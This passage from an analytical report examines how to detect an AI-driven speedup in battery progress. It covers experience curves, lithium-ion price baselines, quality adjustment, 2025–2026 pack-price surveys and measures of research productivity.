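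PNNL built working prototype batteries with the material, and public reports do not appear to confirm any later stage. Microsoft said hundreds of batteries would have to go through thousands of cycles before commercial use. Brian Abrahamson, PNNL's chief digital officer, cautioned that the chemistry might not work at a larger scale and stressed how quickly the team had found the material. The 80 hours cover only the design stage. Microsoft had published the first screening results by August 2023, so a dataset of development times should list this material as unfinished after more than three years.

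Newer cases are at similar or earlier stages. In June 2026 Aalto University announced that physicists had used machine learning to find two new superconductors, but this was a laboratory result, not a product. A carbon-capture material that the start-up Orbital Materials designed with AI got closer to use. In December 2024 Amazon agreed to pilot it at one data center, but a pilot tests whether a material works outside the laboratory, not whether customers will buy it.

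Other companies have raised large sums before naming a product, but neither investment nor forecasts show that a material has passed a stage of development. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025. In Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*, its co-founder Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on GNoME at Google DeepMind, says he is more confident about AI for materials than he was a year earlier. The journalist David Rotman, quoted by MIT's materials department (MIT DMSE, 2025), forecasts that companies such as Lila Sciences could shorten discovery from decades to "a few years or less" if they succeed.

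Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in physics for work on graphene, said at a forum in 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from five or six years of AI materials research, according to Guangming Daily. New materials normally take 10 to 20 years to reach the market, so few from that period would have done so yet, even if some eventually turn out to be important.

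## Prices and experience curves

A better battery material can lower prices only once a manufacturer sells it in quantity, so prices are the last measure to respond to faster research. They are useful because they reflect everything a buyer pays for, including the scale-up and factory work that is missing from papers and laboratory records.

The price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. If AI fit three years of that decline into one, prices would fall by about 34% a year. A fall that large would be easy to see, but it could have causes other than AI. In 2025 the price of battery packs for stationary storage fell by 45%, largely because Chinese factories could make far more cells than buyers needed.

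### Moore's law and Wright's law

Analysts describe falling costs with two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, has costs falling by a constant percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−m × t)

where C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the logarithmic rate of decline. (In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years.) Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes in the 1930s, has costs falling with experience instead of time:

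C = C₁ × X^(−w)

where X is the total quantity ever produced, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how strongly costs respond.

People usually quote a learning rate instead of w. The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. A doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). With w = 0.322, the learning rate is 20%, and a cell that costs $100 when the industry has made a million would cost $80 after two million, $64 after four million and $51 after eight million.

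The two rules look very different, but they give the same result whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. If X grows at a logarithmic rate g, Wright's law becomes

C = constant × e^(−w × g × t)

which is Moore's law with m = w × g. Someone who has only these data cannot tell whether time or production made the product cheaper.

Nagy and colleagues tested both rules and four others on their 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year, forecast later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was "not far behind" (quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also gives Wright's law only a slight advantage. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount.

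Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, explain that Moore's law and Wright's law have forecast costs about equally well because production has grown roughly exponentially in every dataset studied so far. They expect that growth to slow for solar and wind power, which at present rates would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, but $12–15 under Wright's law in plausible scenarios.

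Batteries may reach the same point while analysts are looking for an effect of AI. The quantity of batteries going into electric vehicles rose more than sevenfold from 2020 to 2025, or about 48% a year, but by just under 30% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). If growth in cumulative production slowed to 30% a year, a 20% learning rate would reduce prices by only 8% a year. If prices nevertheless kept falling by 13% a year, progress would be unchanged by the standard of Moore's law but 1.65 times faster than Wright's law predicts. Past data can't be used to determine which baseline is right, because the two laws' predictions have hardly ever differed.

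### Whether more production makes products cheaper

Governments that subsidize batteries or solar panels often rely on Wright's law, since it seems to imply that raising production will lower costs. But lower prices could also lead people to buy more, which would raise production. In peacetime both effects usually occur at once.

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer used the Second World War to separate the effects of experience and time on costs. The US government ordered military equipment to win the war, not because the equipment had become cheap. Production also rose and fell too abruptly to follow a smooth exponential, so time and cumulative production were less closely correlated than usual. The paper attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a trend over time that did not depend on how much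 factories produced.

If the same split applied to batteries, doubling the logarithmic growth of production would raise the yearly price fall from 13% to about 19%, whereas Wright's law predicts 24%. Wartime factories worked under unusual conditions, so the split could well differ for batteries. But the study is good evidence that neither law is the whole explanation. AI that improved research would probably affect the part of the price fall that does not depend on production, which an experience curve leaves out.

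### The lithium-ion baseline

The most careful record of battery prices is Ziegler and Trancik's *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (2021). They collected 25 series of cell prices or costs, traced them to their original sources where they could, and converted them to 2018 dollars per kilowatt-hour (kWh). They then averaged the most reliable into one series for all cells and another for cylindrical cells, the oldest type.

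Prices fell by about 97% after lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. The rates from 1992 to 2016 were:

| | All cells | Cylindrical cells |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price per kWh | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Learning rate | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| Yearly fall, also counting energy density | 17.1% | 17.4% |
| Learning rate, also counting energy density | 26.6% | 30.9% |

The individual price series that Ziegler and Trancik combined showed yearly falls of 4.8% to 23%. Some covered only a few years or one type of cell. In an ordinary decade, with prices falling 13% a year, an analyst who used 4.8% as the baseline would find a 2.8-fold speedup, while one who used 23% would conclude that the rate of progress had almost halved. When Ziegler and Trancik extrapolated the price data behind earlier studies, the dates at which cells would reach $75 per kWh ranged from 2009 to 2027.

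Published learning rates for lithium-ion cells vary as much, from 14% to 30%. Ziegler and Trancik could reproduce most of that range from a single pair of price and production series by choosing different periods of seven years or more. The unit of production matters less. Measuring production in megawatt-hours instead of cells lowers the learning rate for all cells from 20.4% to 18.9%, because the energy per cell increased, which makes production appear to have grown faster.

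Time, cumulative production and cumulative patent filings each explained between 88% and 96% of the variation in prices. Patent filings fit slightly better than the other two, with prices falling 40% for each doubling of cumulative filings. All three rose steadily over the same 24 years, so a good fit is little evidence of which one brought prices down.

### How an experience curve can hide a speedup

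The prices of cylindrical cells and of all cells fell equally fast, but the learning rate was higher for cylindrical cells because their production grew more slowly, so the same fall in price was spread over fewer doublings. Chemicals are a more extreme case. In the comparison by Ziegler and Trancik, chemical prices fell by 6.1% a year on average, less than half the rate for lithium-ion cells, but the average learning rate for chemicals was 28%.

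A learning rate cannot show on its own whether progress has sped up, because the yearly fall in price also depends on how fast production grows. If prices fell about 13% a year with a learning rate of about 20%, dividing the logarithmic rate of decline, 0.139, by the experience exponent w, 0.322, gives 0.433, or growth in cumulative production of 54% a year. This is consistent with the market data, in which yearly output after 1992 grew about 12,600-fold in number of cells and 50,000-fold in energy capacity, or between 44% and 57% a year.

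Now suppose AI doubles the logarithmic rate of decline, so that each year brings two ordinary years of price falls. The price then falls to 0.87 × 0.87, or 76%, of its level a year earlier. What happens to the learning rate depends on production:

| Scenario | Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13% | 54% | 20% |
| AI doubles the price decline, production grows as before | 24% | 54% | 36% |
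| AI doubles the price decline, production growth also doubles | 24% | 137% | 20% |
| AI has no effect, production growth halves | 13% | 24% | 36% |

(The doublings and halvings are of logarithmic rates.)

If cheaper batteries sell so well that production growth doubles too, the learning rate stays at 20% and the experience curve does not show the acceleration. If production growth slows while prices keep falling at their old pace, the learning rate rises to 36% without any acceleration. Mistaking slower production growth for faster progress is the more likely error in the coming years, because battery markets cannot keep growing by 54% a year for long.

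Production could not realistically grow 137% a year for a decade, because cumulative production would rise more than 5,000-fold. A smaller rise in production growth could still hide much of the speedup. If the logarithmic growth rate of production rose by half, the learning rate would be about 26%, which is within the range already published for the years before AI. Analysts should therefore plot both price and production against time before they calculate a learning rate.

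### Adjusting prices for quality

A kilowatt-hour of storage took up much less space in 2016 than in 1992, which made it a better product. The energy density of the best cells rose from about 200 watt-hours per liter in 1991 to over 700 in 2018. Manufacturers could have used some of the effort that went into this increase to make cheaper cells instead.

Ziegler and Trancik account for this by dividing the price per kWh by energy density:

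quality-adjusted price = (price per kWh) / (watt-hours per liter)

If a cell's price falls by 10% while its energy density rises by 5%, its price adjusted for energy density falls to 0.90 / 1.05 of its old value, a drop of 14%. Energy density was measured as the 98th percentile of the cells on sale each year instead of the maximum. The adjustment raises the yearly price decline for all cells from 13.1% to 17.1%.

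In their formula, Ziegler and Trancik assume that a 1% gain in energy density is worth as much to buyers as a 1% price cut. They had no survey of buyers to base this on and describe it as a first attempt. If density mattered half as much, the yearly decline would be about 15%. A phone maker might value density more than they assume, while the owner of a grid battery would hardly value it. Ziegler and Trancik also had too little data to include battery lifetime, which matters a great deal for grid storage.

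Ignoring quality can make progress seem to stop. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). Ford then moved on to the Model A and worked on improving comfort, performance and safety. Ziegler and Trancik note that neither the price per car nor the price per pound captured those gains.

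In batteries, the recent error may be in the other direction. Lithium iron phosphate packs cost an average of $81 per kWh in 2025, compared with $128 for nickel manganese cobalt packs, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). If the cheaper type's share of sales rose from 50% to 70%, the average price would drop by 9% even if neither type became cheaper. Lithium iron phosphate cells store less energy per liter, so the quality-adjusted price would fall by less. A separate price series for each chemistry would avoid this problem, but would leave out the real savings from engineering that made lithium iron phosphate good enough for more cars.

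### How much of the decline came from research

Neither law separates research from the other reasons that costs fall. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) tried to do so in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*. They wrote an equation that calculates the cost of making a cylindrical cell from its ingredients, their prices, the share of material that factories waste, and other costs such as labor and equipment. They applied it to cells from 1995–2000 and from 2010–2015, then calculated how much each change between the two periods had contributed to the fall in cost.

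For example, the price of the cathode material fell from $87 to $40 per kilogram, while its capacity rose from 139 to 180 milliamp-hours per gram. The cost of the material for one amp-hour therefore fell from $0.63 to $0.22. If only the price had changed, it would have fallen to $0.29, and if only the capacity had changed, to $0.48. On a logarithmic scale, the lower price accounts for three-quarters of the saving and the higher capacity for one-quarter. The full model divides the saving among many variables at once.

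For the whole cell, efforts to pack in more charge accounted for about 38% of the cost decline, cheaper cathode materials for 18%, and lower non-material costs for 14%. When Ziegler and colleagues sorted the changes by underlying cause, public and private research and development accounted for more than half of the decline, and most of that contribution came from chemistry and materials science. Economies of scale were the second-largest cause. Ziegler told Chandler (2021), in *The reasons behind lithium-ion batteries’ rapid cost decline*, that research remained the biggest contributor long after the first cells went on sale, when some analysts had expected it to matter less.

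This share affects how much AI could do to prices. If research causes a share r of the price decline and AI makes that part s times faster, the speedup in prices is

speedup = (1 − r) + r × s

With r at 0.5, tripling the contribution of research would double the rate at which prices fall, and multiplying it by five would triple the rate. This speedup has no upper limit because savings from research add to those from bigger factories and don't have to come after them, unlike the stages of a project that must follow one another, where the slow stages limit the speedup.

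The calculation is rough because it treats a share of past savings in dollars as a share of the yearly rate. The research share is also uncertain, because a change such as less wasted material could come from a laboratory or from workers learning to run a machine better. The estimate covers only cylindrical cells with high energy density up to 2015. Battery factories have grown much larger since then, so economies of scale may have contributed more in the last decade.

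### What moved battery prices in 2025 and 2026

BloombergNEF, a research firm, has surveyed the price of battery packs every year since 2010. A pack contains the cells along with their casing and electronics. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, reports the 2026 results, and Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024:

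| Survey | Average pack | Change after inflation | Packs for stationary storage | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $139 per kWh | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $115 | −20% | – | – |
| 2025 | $108 | −8% | $70 per kWh | −45% |
| 2026 | $117 | +5% | $89 | +23% |

The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 5%, from $111 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 to $117 in 2026, both in 2026 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). Without the inflation adjustment, the 2025 average was $108, which makes the rise look like 8%. An analyst who built a price series from each year's headline figure would repeat this error every year.

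The rise was only the second since the survey began. A year earlier, BloombergNEF had forecast a 3% fall to $105 (EVXL, *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts*, 2025).

The explanations for the rise are unrelated to research. Demand for stationary storage grew faster than expected, especially in China, and lithium iron phosphate cells became scarce just as materials became more expensive. China also cut its tax rebate on exported batteries from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and introduced a 2% consumption tax in September, according to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (Lu, 2026). The rebate will end in January 2027, and the consumption tax will double to 4% in September 2027.

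The survey prices include tariffs, which made them diverge by region. Pack prices rose 16% to $145 per kWh in North America and 2% to $88 in China, but fell 4% to $130 in Europe. According to BloombergNEF, many Chinese companies had already redirected exports from the US to Europe in 2025 and cut their prices there. European and American analysts could therefore draw opposite conclusions about progress from the prices of much the same batteries.

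Storage pack prices would have given the most misleading signal. They fell 45% in 2025, 4.3 times the normal logarithmic rate for lithium-ion cells, which would have counted as a multi-fold speedup. After rising in 2026, they were still 32% lower than in 2024, an average fall of about 18% a year. Across packs of all kinds, prices fell only 3% in total over the same two years.

Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research, told Kothari that such swings can affect prices in the near term but are typically too small to alter the path over five or ten years. The long record supports this. McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* gives an average pack price of $1,474 per kWh in 2010, which implies an average decline of 16% a year up to 2025. Including 2026 lowers the average annual decline to about 15%. How long an analyst has to wait also depends on whether a bad year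 is followed by recovery. Farmer and Lafond assume that it mostly isn't, and model costs as a random walk with drift, in which each year's surprise permanently shifts the later path.

AI may be one reason prices rose. Data centers buy stationary batteries, so building more data centers for AI adds to demand. AI could speed up battery research and push up battery prices at the same time, and a price series would show only the combined effect.

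### Raw materials, margins and overcapacity

Research can make a factory more efficient, but it can do little to lower the market price of lithium. If part of a product's cost does not fall, that part sets a floor on the total cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer found such a floor for onshore wind. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. If this continues, the cost of wind electricity will approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour, however cheap the turbines become.

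Suppose that $30 of a $117 battery pack pays for raw materials whose price never changes, and that the other $87 falls by 13% a year. After ten years the pack would cost about $52. If AI doubled the logarithmic rate at which the other costs fall, the pack would cost about $35. Its total price would have fallen only 1.46 times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as without AI.

Chemists can sometimes lower the floor by switching to cheaper elements. Lithium iron phosphate contains no nickel or cobalt, and sodium-ion batteries need no lithium. Sodium-ion cells still cost $80 per kWh in China in 2026, compared with a global average of $58 for lithium iron phosphate, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). AI might help most by making such substitutes work. If so, a forecast that treats the floor as fixed would underestimate AI's effect.

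Material prices also add a lot of noise. According to the IEA, lithium cost more than twice as much at the start of 2026 as a year earlier, though still about 70% less than at its 2022 peak. Tian Qingjun, an executive at the Chinese energy company Envision, told Lu that lithium carbonate had since dropped from about 210,000 yuan a ton to around 80,000. Tian expected this alone to cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15%, which is more than a typical year of progress in cells would cut it.

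Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. If a manufacturer's margin shrinks from 15% of the price to 5%, the price drops by about 11% while the cost of making the battery stays the same. Such a drop can happen only once, but it is nearly as large as the price decline from a year of normal progress.

Battery makers have strong reasons to cut prices because capacity far exceeds demand. The IEA puts global capacity to make lithium-ion batteries at more than 4 terawatt-hours a year at the end of 2025. Electric vehicles used 1.2 terawatt-hours that year, over 70% of all batteries installed, so total demand was less than half of capacity. McKerracher reports that China alone made over twice as many storage cells as the whole world installed.

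It is less clear how much of the long price decline came from thinner margins. McKerracher argues that margins cannot fully explain the 2025 fall, since they dipped only slightly in the first half of the year, and that real innovation continued. The IEA's figures partly support this. CATL, the largest battery maker, earned an operating margin of 18% in 2025, up from 10–15% in the preceding years. But the South Korean company LG Energy Solution would have lost about $650 million in 2024 without US tax credits, and many leading makers of cathode materials have sold at a significant loss since 2023. Cathode material accounts for 25–30% of the cost of making a lithium iron phosphate cell and 40–50% for a nickel-based cell, so battery makers could profit from cathode prices that their suppliers could not sustain.

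Companies sell at a loss for years for reasons such as gaining market share, although doing so just to fake progress would be expensive. Low prices are therefore weaker evidence of progress in an industry with this much spare capacity than in one where factories run at full capacity and suppliers make money.

### Whether modelled costs are better than prices

A model like that of Ziegler, Song and Trancik avoids several of these problems because it estimates the cost of making a cell rather than its price. It therefore excludes tariffs on finished batteries and manufacturers' profits. The model can also show which part of the cell became cheaper, so an analyst could check whether the savings came from a material that researchers found with AI.

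The main drawback is that cost data are hard to get, because companies keep their costs secret. Ziegler and colleagues had to piece together more than 15,000 data points from about 280 sources, including reports by people who had cut cells open. Even then, they had too little data to go beyond 2015 and could compare only two periods of about five years each, which is too few to show when progress sped up. In their price study, Ziegler and Trancik left out modelled costs and used reported figures, most of them prices.

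Models also depend on assumptions that may bias the results toward what the modeler expects. A modeler who believes AI has reduced factory waste might assume a higher yield, which would lower the estimated cost before anyone had measured an improvement.

A compromise is to adjust observed prices for changes in the cost of materials. Suppose a pack sells for $111 per kWh and contains 0.6 kilograms of a lithium compound per kWh. If the compound's price rises from $10 to $20 per kilogram, the pack costs $6 more per kWh to make. If it then sells for $114 per kWh, its price has risen by 3%, but at the old lithium price it would have sold for $108, 3% less than before. Manufacturers with long-term contracts pay the new price only after a delay, so the correction should use the price they paid where that is known. Analysts could make a similar correction for margins at companies that publish accounts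 for their battery business, although this would miss losses further up the supply chain.

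## Progress per unit of research effort

Lithium-ion cell prices fell by about 13% a year from 1992 to 2016, but growing numbers of patents suggest that each year's fall took more research than the last. Research productivity accounts for this by dividing the rate of improvement by research effort. It has fallen by several percent a year in most fields where economists have measured it, so even constant productivity over the next decade could be a sign of acceleration. Research effort is hard to measure, especially once AI does some of the research. The same results can look like a doubling of productivity if analysts leave out the cost of AI, or a rise of one-third if they include it.

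### How to count effective researchers

The standard method comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome / effective number of researchers

and work out the number of researchers from money:

effective number of researchers = research spending / yearly pay of a skilled worker

Suppose a field spends $300 million a year when skilled workers earn $60,000, and later spends $1.2 billion when they earn $120,000. Spending has quadrupled, but the effective number of researchers has doubled, from 5,000 to 10,000. If the field improves by 5% a year throughout, its research productivity has halved.

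Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by researchers' pay instead of consumer prices because salaries tend to rise faster than prices. A laboratory whose budget only kept up with salaries would have the same staff every year, but dividing by prices would make its effort appear to grow. Using pay also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as laboratories pay them less. Money spent on equipment counts as the number of researchers it could have paid for.

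### Falling productivity in chips, crops and medicine

These are some of their results:

| Outcome | Period | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yield, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn yield, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Cotton yield, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
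| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% |

For the whole economy, the outcome is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. Research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years.

Chips are the closest of these cases to materials research. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year throughout, while research effort rose 18-fold, a figure unchanged in the final version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. Other reasonable definitions of whose spending counts give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. For Intel alone, research productivity fell 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its later growth is a poor guide to the industry's. An analyst who tracked only today's largest battery maker would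 be misled in the same way.

The results for medicine depend even more on how researchers measure effort. Spending on each disease is hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues counted publications instead. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved per cancer publication fell by a factor of 1.2, while the years saved per clinical trial publication fell by a factor of 4.8. Both measures rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so productivity doesn't always decline steadily.

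Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded US companies, using growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as the outcome. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. This evidence is weaker because a company's sales depend on much besides its research. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found a similar decline among companies in China and Germany, which suggests that the decline is not limited to the United States.

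Rapid progress can itself make research productivity fall quickly. Bloom and colleagues represent rising difficulty with the term A^(−β), as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does, where A is the level already reached. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. Each doubling of transistor numbers made the next only about 15% harder, but productivity still fell quickly because the doublings came every two years. A battery baseline should allow for this effect, because if research spending rises sharply and batteries improve faster, productivity will probably fall faster too, even if AI is helping.

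### Whether ideas are really harder to find

Most critics accept that growth per researcher has fallen but dispute what the fall means. One objection is that the method measures ideas by percentage growth. A battery that gains 10 watt-hours per kilogram every year grows by 5% when it stores 200 and by 3.3% when it stores 300. If research effort stayed constant, measured research productivity would fall by a third, even though researchers added as much energy per kilogram each year as before. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence that US productivity also grows by amounts that do not rise with its level.

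Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For life expectancy, which rises in a straight line, they use years gained instead of percentages. Measuring growth in percentages could explain only part of the decline. If the economy had gained the same absolute amount of productivity each year while research effort rose 23-fold, gains per researcher would still have fallen 23-fold, compared with the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues report.

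The method also compares each year's growth with the same year's research. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that research takes years to affect growth and that its results can lose their value. For example, pests evolve to attack resistant crops, so some agricultural research only keeps yields from falling. In the models that Alston and Pardey prefer, constant research spending eventually produces no growth, even though researchers are as productive as ever. They agree, however, that growth per unit of effort has fallen, and their own version of the economy-wide measure fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005.

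The argument about lost value applies less to battery performance than to crops, whose yields pests can erode. For batteries, the delay between research effort and progress matters more. If effort grew steadily, ignoring the delay would change the measured level of productivity but not its trend. Battery investment grows unevenly, so the trend can be distorted too. Suppose research spending doubles in 2026 and the pace of progress doubles five years later. Without a correction for the delay, productivity would seem to halve in 2026 and double in 2031, and an analyst could easily credit AI with the recovery.

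Other economists separate the production of ideas from their effect on growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked US companies' research spending to their patents. A 10% rise in a company's research spending went with about 2.6% more patents in 1977 and 4.8% more in 2016. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar tripled, and argues that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative companies. For instance, if farmers didn't buy a better seed, average yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

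Fort and colleagues defend patents as a measure of ideas. They argue that the link between patents and companies' productivity growth should have weakened if patents had become less valuable, and it has not. They concede that ideas outside patents could have become harder to find.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They infer that innovations also become obsolete faster because rivals replace them. They doubt that managers would have kept raising research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8–10% a year. But Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better computer chips grew so fast that more research was worth paying for even as each improvement became more expensive.

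These findings can all be true, because a company can earn more from its research while the industry advances more slowly per researcher. The cause of the decline matters for detecting AI's effect on batteries. If research still produces as many good ideas but markets fail to use them, AI could speed up improvements in laboratory batteries without lowering prices much.

The economy-wide decline in research productivity could be misleading if the economy keeps adding products, because the number of researchers per product might be constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single products such as corn, and still found a decline. The OECD attributes the opposite objection to Guzey and Rischel, who argue that studies of individual technologies miss the creation of new ones. Bloom and colleagues reply that if growth came only from new products, economy-wide research productivity should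 have stayed constant, but it fell sharply. They admit that research on new products could be as productive as ever if the effort going into it had not grown.

### Building a baseline for batteries

An analyst could apply Bloom and colleagues' method to batteries, solar cells or chemicals, none of which they studied. Applying it to batteries takes five steps.

The price of lithium-ion cells is a convenient outcome measure because its baseline is well documented. The research spending in the denominator should cover the same technology as the outcome. For lithium-ion prices, the denominator should exclude spending on sodium-ion research, except for work that benefits both technologies.

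The IEA publishes its member governments' energy research budgets, but China is not a full member, so data on its public spending has to come from elsewhere. Battery companies listed on stock exchanges report research spending in their accounts. A company like Samsung also makes phones and chips, so an analyst has to estimate the battery share. For chip research, Bloom and colleagues estimated the chip share from the share of a company's patents that concerned chips. The analyst must also count government grants to companies only once. The early data needs to include small companies that later failed, or effort will seem to have grown faster than it did.

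Dividing research spending by researchers' pay gives an estimate of the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues used US pay even for foreign chip companies. For batteries, using each country's own pay would be better, because a dollar hires more researchers in China than in the United States.

The calculation requires an assumed delay between research effort and the progress it produces. Alston and Pardey cite a middle estimate of 6.5 years for research in general, though models of agricultural research assume effects that last 35 to 50 years. Five years would be a reasonable first choice for improvements to existing battery cells, but the analyst should repeat the calculation with three and ten.

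**Divide.** In the example below, the price decline is the real average for 1992–2016, applied to both dates. All other inputs are invented.

| | Research in 1995, result in 2000 | Research in 2010, result in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in China | $25 million | $800 million |
| Yearly pay in China | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Spending elsewhere | $1 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Yearly pay elsewhere | $50,000 | $80,000 |
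| Effective researchers | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly fall in price | 13% | 13% |
| Price fall per 10,000 researchers | 5.2 points | 1.3 points |

Research productivity falls by a factor of four in 15 years, or 8.8% a year. The decline would be 7.1% a year without China, and 7.9% if Chinese researchers' pay were replaced with pay from elsewhere. If 8.8% were the normal trend, we would expect productivity to fall by another 60% over the next ten years. If productivity stayed constant instead, it would be 2.5 times as high after ten years as the trend predicts.

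Ziegler and Trancik's finding that prices fell 40% with each doubling of cumulative patent filings allows a cruder estimate from real data. Since prices fell 13.1% a year, cumulative filings must have grown by about 21% a year. If research effort grew equally fast, research productivity fell by about 17% a year. The true decline was probably slower, since patents can multiply faster than researchers. But unless filings grew far faster than research effort, productivity in battery research was falling well before AI could have affected it.

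### Whether AI counts as research effort

Bloom and colleagues include equipment and materials in research spending, so their method should also include AI. But some of AI's cost may be missing from research accounts. A company may record a new computing center as a general investment, and a laboratory may pay nothing for computing that a partner donates.

Suppose a field has the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year, and improves by 5% a year. It then spends an extra $500 million a year on AI, and the improvement rate doubles to 10%. The rise in productivity depends on how much of that $500 million the analyst counts:

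| What counts as effort | Effective researchers | Improvement per 1,000 | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and ordinary laboratory costs | 10,000 | 1.00 point | 2.0 times |
| Also $50 million for model subscriptions | 10,500 | 0.95 | 1.9 times |
| Also $250 million for computing | 13,000 | 0.77 | 1.5 times |
| Also $200 million for robots | 15,000 | 0.67 | 1.3 times |

The 2.0 is the gain in progress per scientist, and the 1.3 is the gain in progress per dollar spent. A government that promises to double the productivity of research spending, as one version of the Genesis Mission's goal does, should measure progress against the full cost. This field would then miss the target with a gain of only 1.3, even though its pace of progress has doubled.

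One could also count AI as additional researchers, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does when it adds AI's cognitive labor to human cognitive labor. If AI did as much thinking as 90,000 people, the field would have 100,000 researchers, and its productivity would have fallen by 80%. This count is useful for predicting how much progress a given amount of thinking will produce, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that AI had made battery research worse.

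Falling computing prices also distort measures of productivity. If the price of computing halves, a laboratory can run the same calculations for half the money, and its measured productivity rises even though it discovers nothing more. The saving is real, but it comes from progress in chips and software. Analysts should record the amount of computing as well as its cost.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of growth model to AI research and treats human labor, computing for experiments and computing for running AI models as separate inputs, which makes it possible to model bottlenecks. If each 1% increase in AI labor raised the pace of battery research by 0.3%, ten times as much AI labor would double the pace (10^0.3 is about 2). The gain would be smaller if laboratories ran out of furnaces and test equipment. Cunningham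 and colleagues consider the split of spending among these inputs one of the biggest unknowns even at AI companies, so battery researchers should start recording their own split now.

### Separating productivity from the size of the workforce

Productivity can also change with the number of researchers, since larger groups duplicate more work. Bloom and colleagues ignore this in their main results, partly because pay already adjusts for talent. They also test a version in which progress depends on effort to the power of 0.75. With that exponent, doubling effort multiplies the pace of progress by 1.68, and halving it multiplies the pace by 0.59.

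The last column of this invented example divides the improvement rate by the rate that the change in effort alone would have produced:

| | Effective researchers | Improvement per year | Improvement per 1,000 | Adjusted for duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 points | 1.00 |
| Investment doubles, with AI | 20,000 | 10% | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| Companies use AI to halve costs | 5,000 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.68 |
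| Investment halves, without AI | 5,000 | 3% | 0.6 | 1.01 |

If investment and progress both double, simple productivity (progress divided by research effort) stays flat and does not show AI's 19% contribution. Productivity doubles if companies use AI to cut costs, even though batteries improve no faster. It also rises by a fifth if investment halves without AI, because fewer researchers duplicate one another's work.

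The adjustment depends on an exponent whose value is not agreed, as Bloom and colleagues point out. In the case where investment doubled, an exponent of 1 would mean that AI contributed nothing, while an exponent of 0.5 would mean that AI raised the pace by 41%. Analysts could try to estimate the exponent for batteries from funding booms and cuts that happened before AI could have affected the results.

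## How many years of data a speedup needs before it shows

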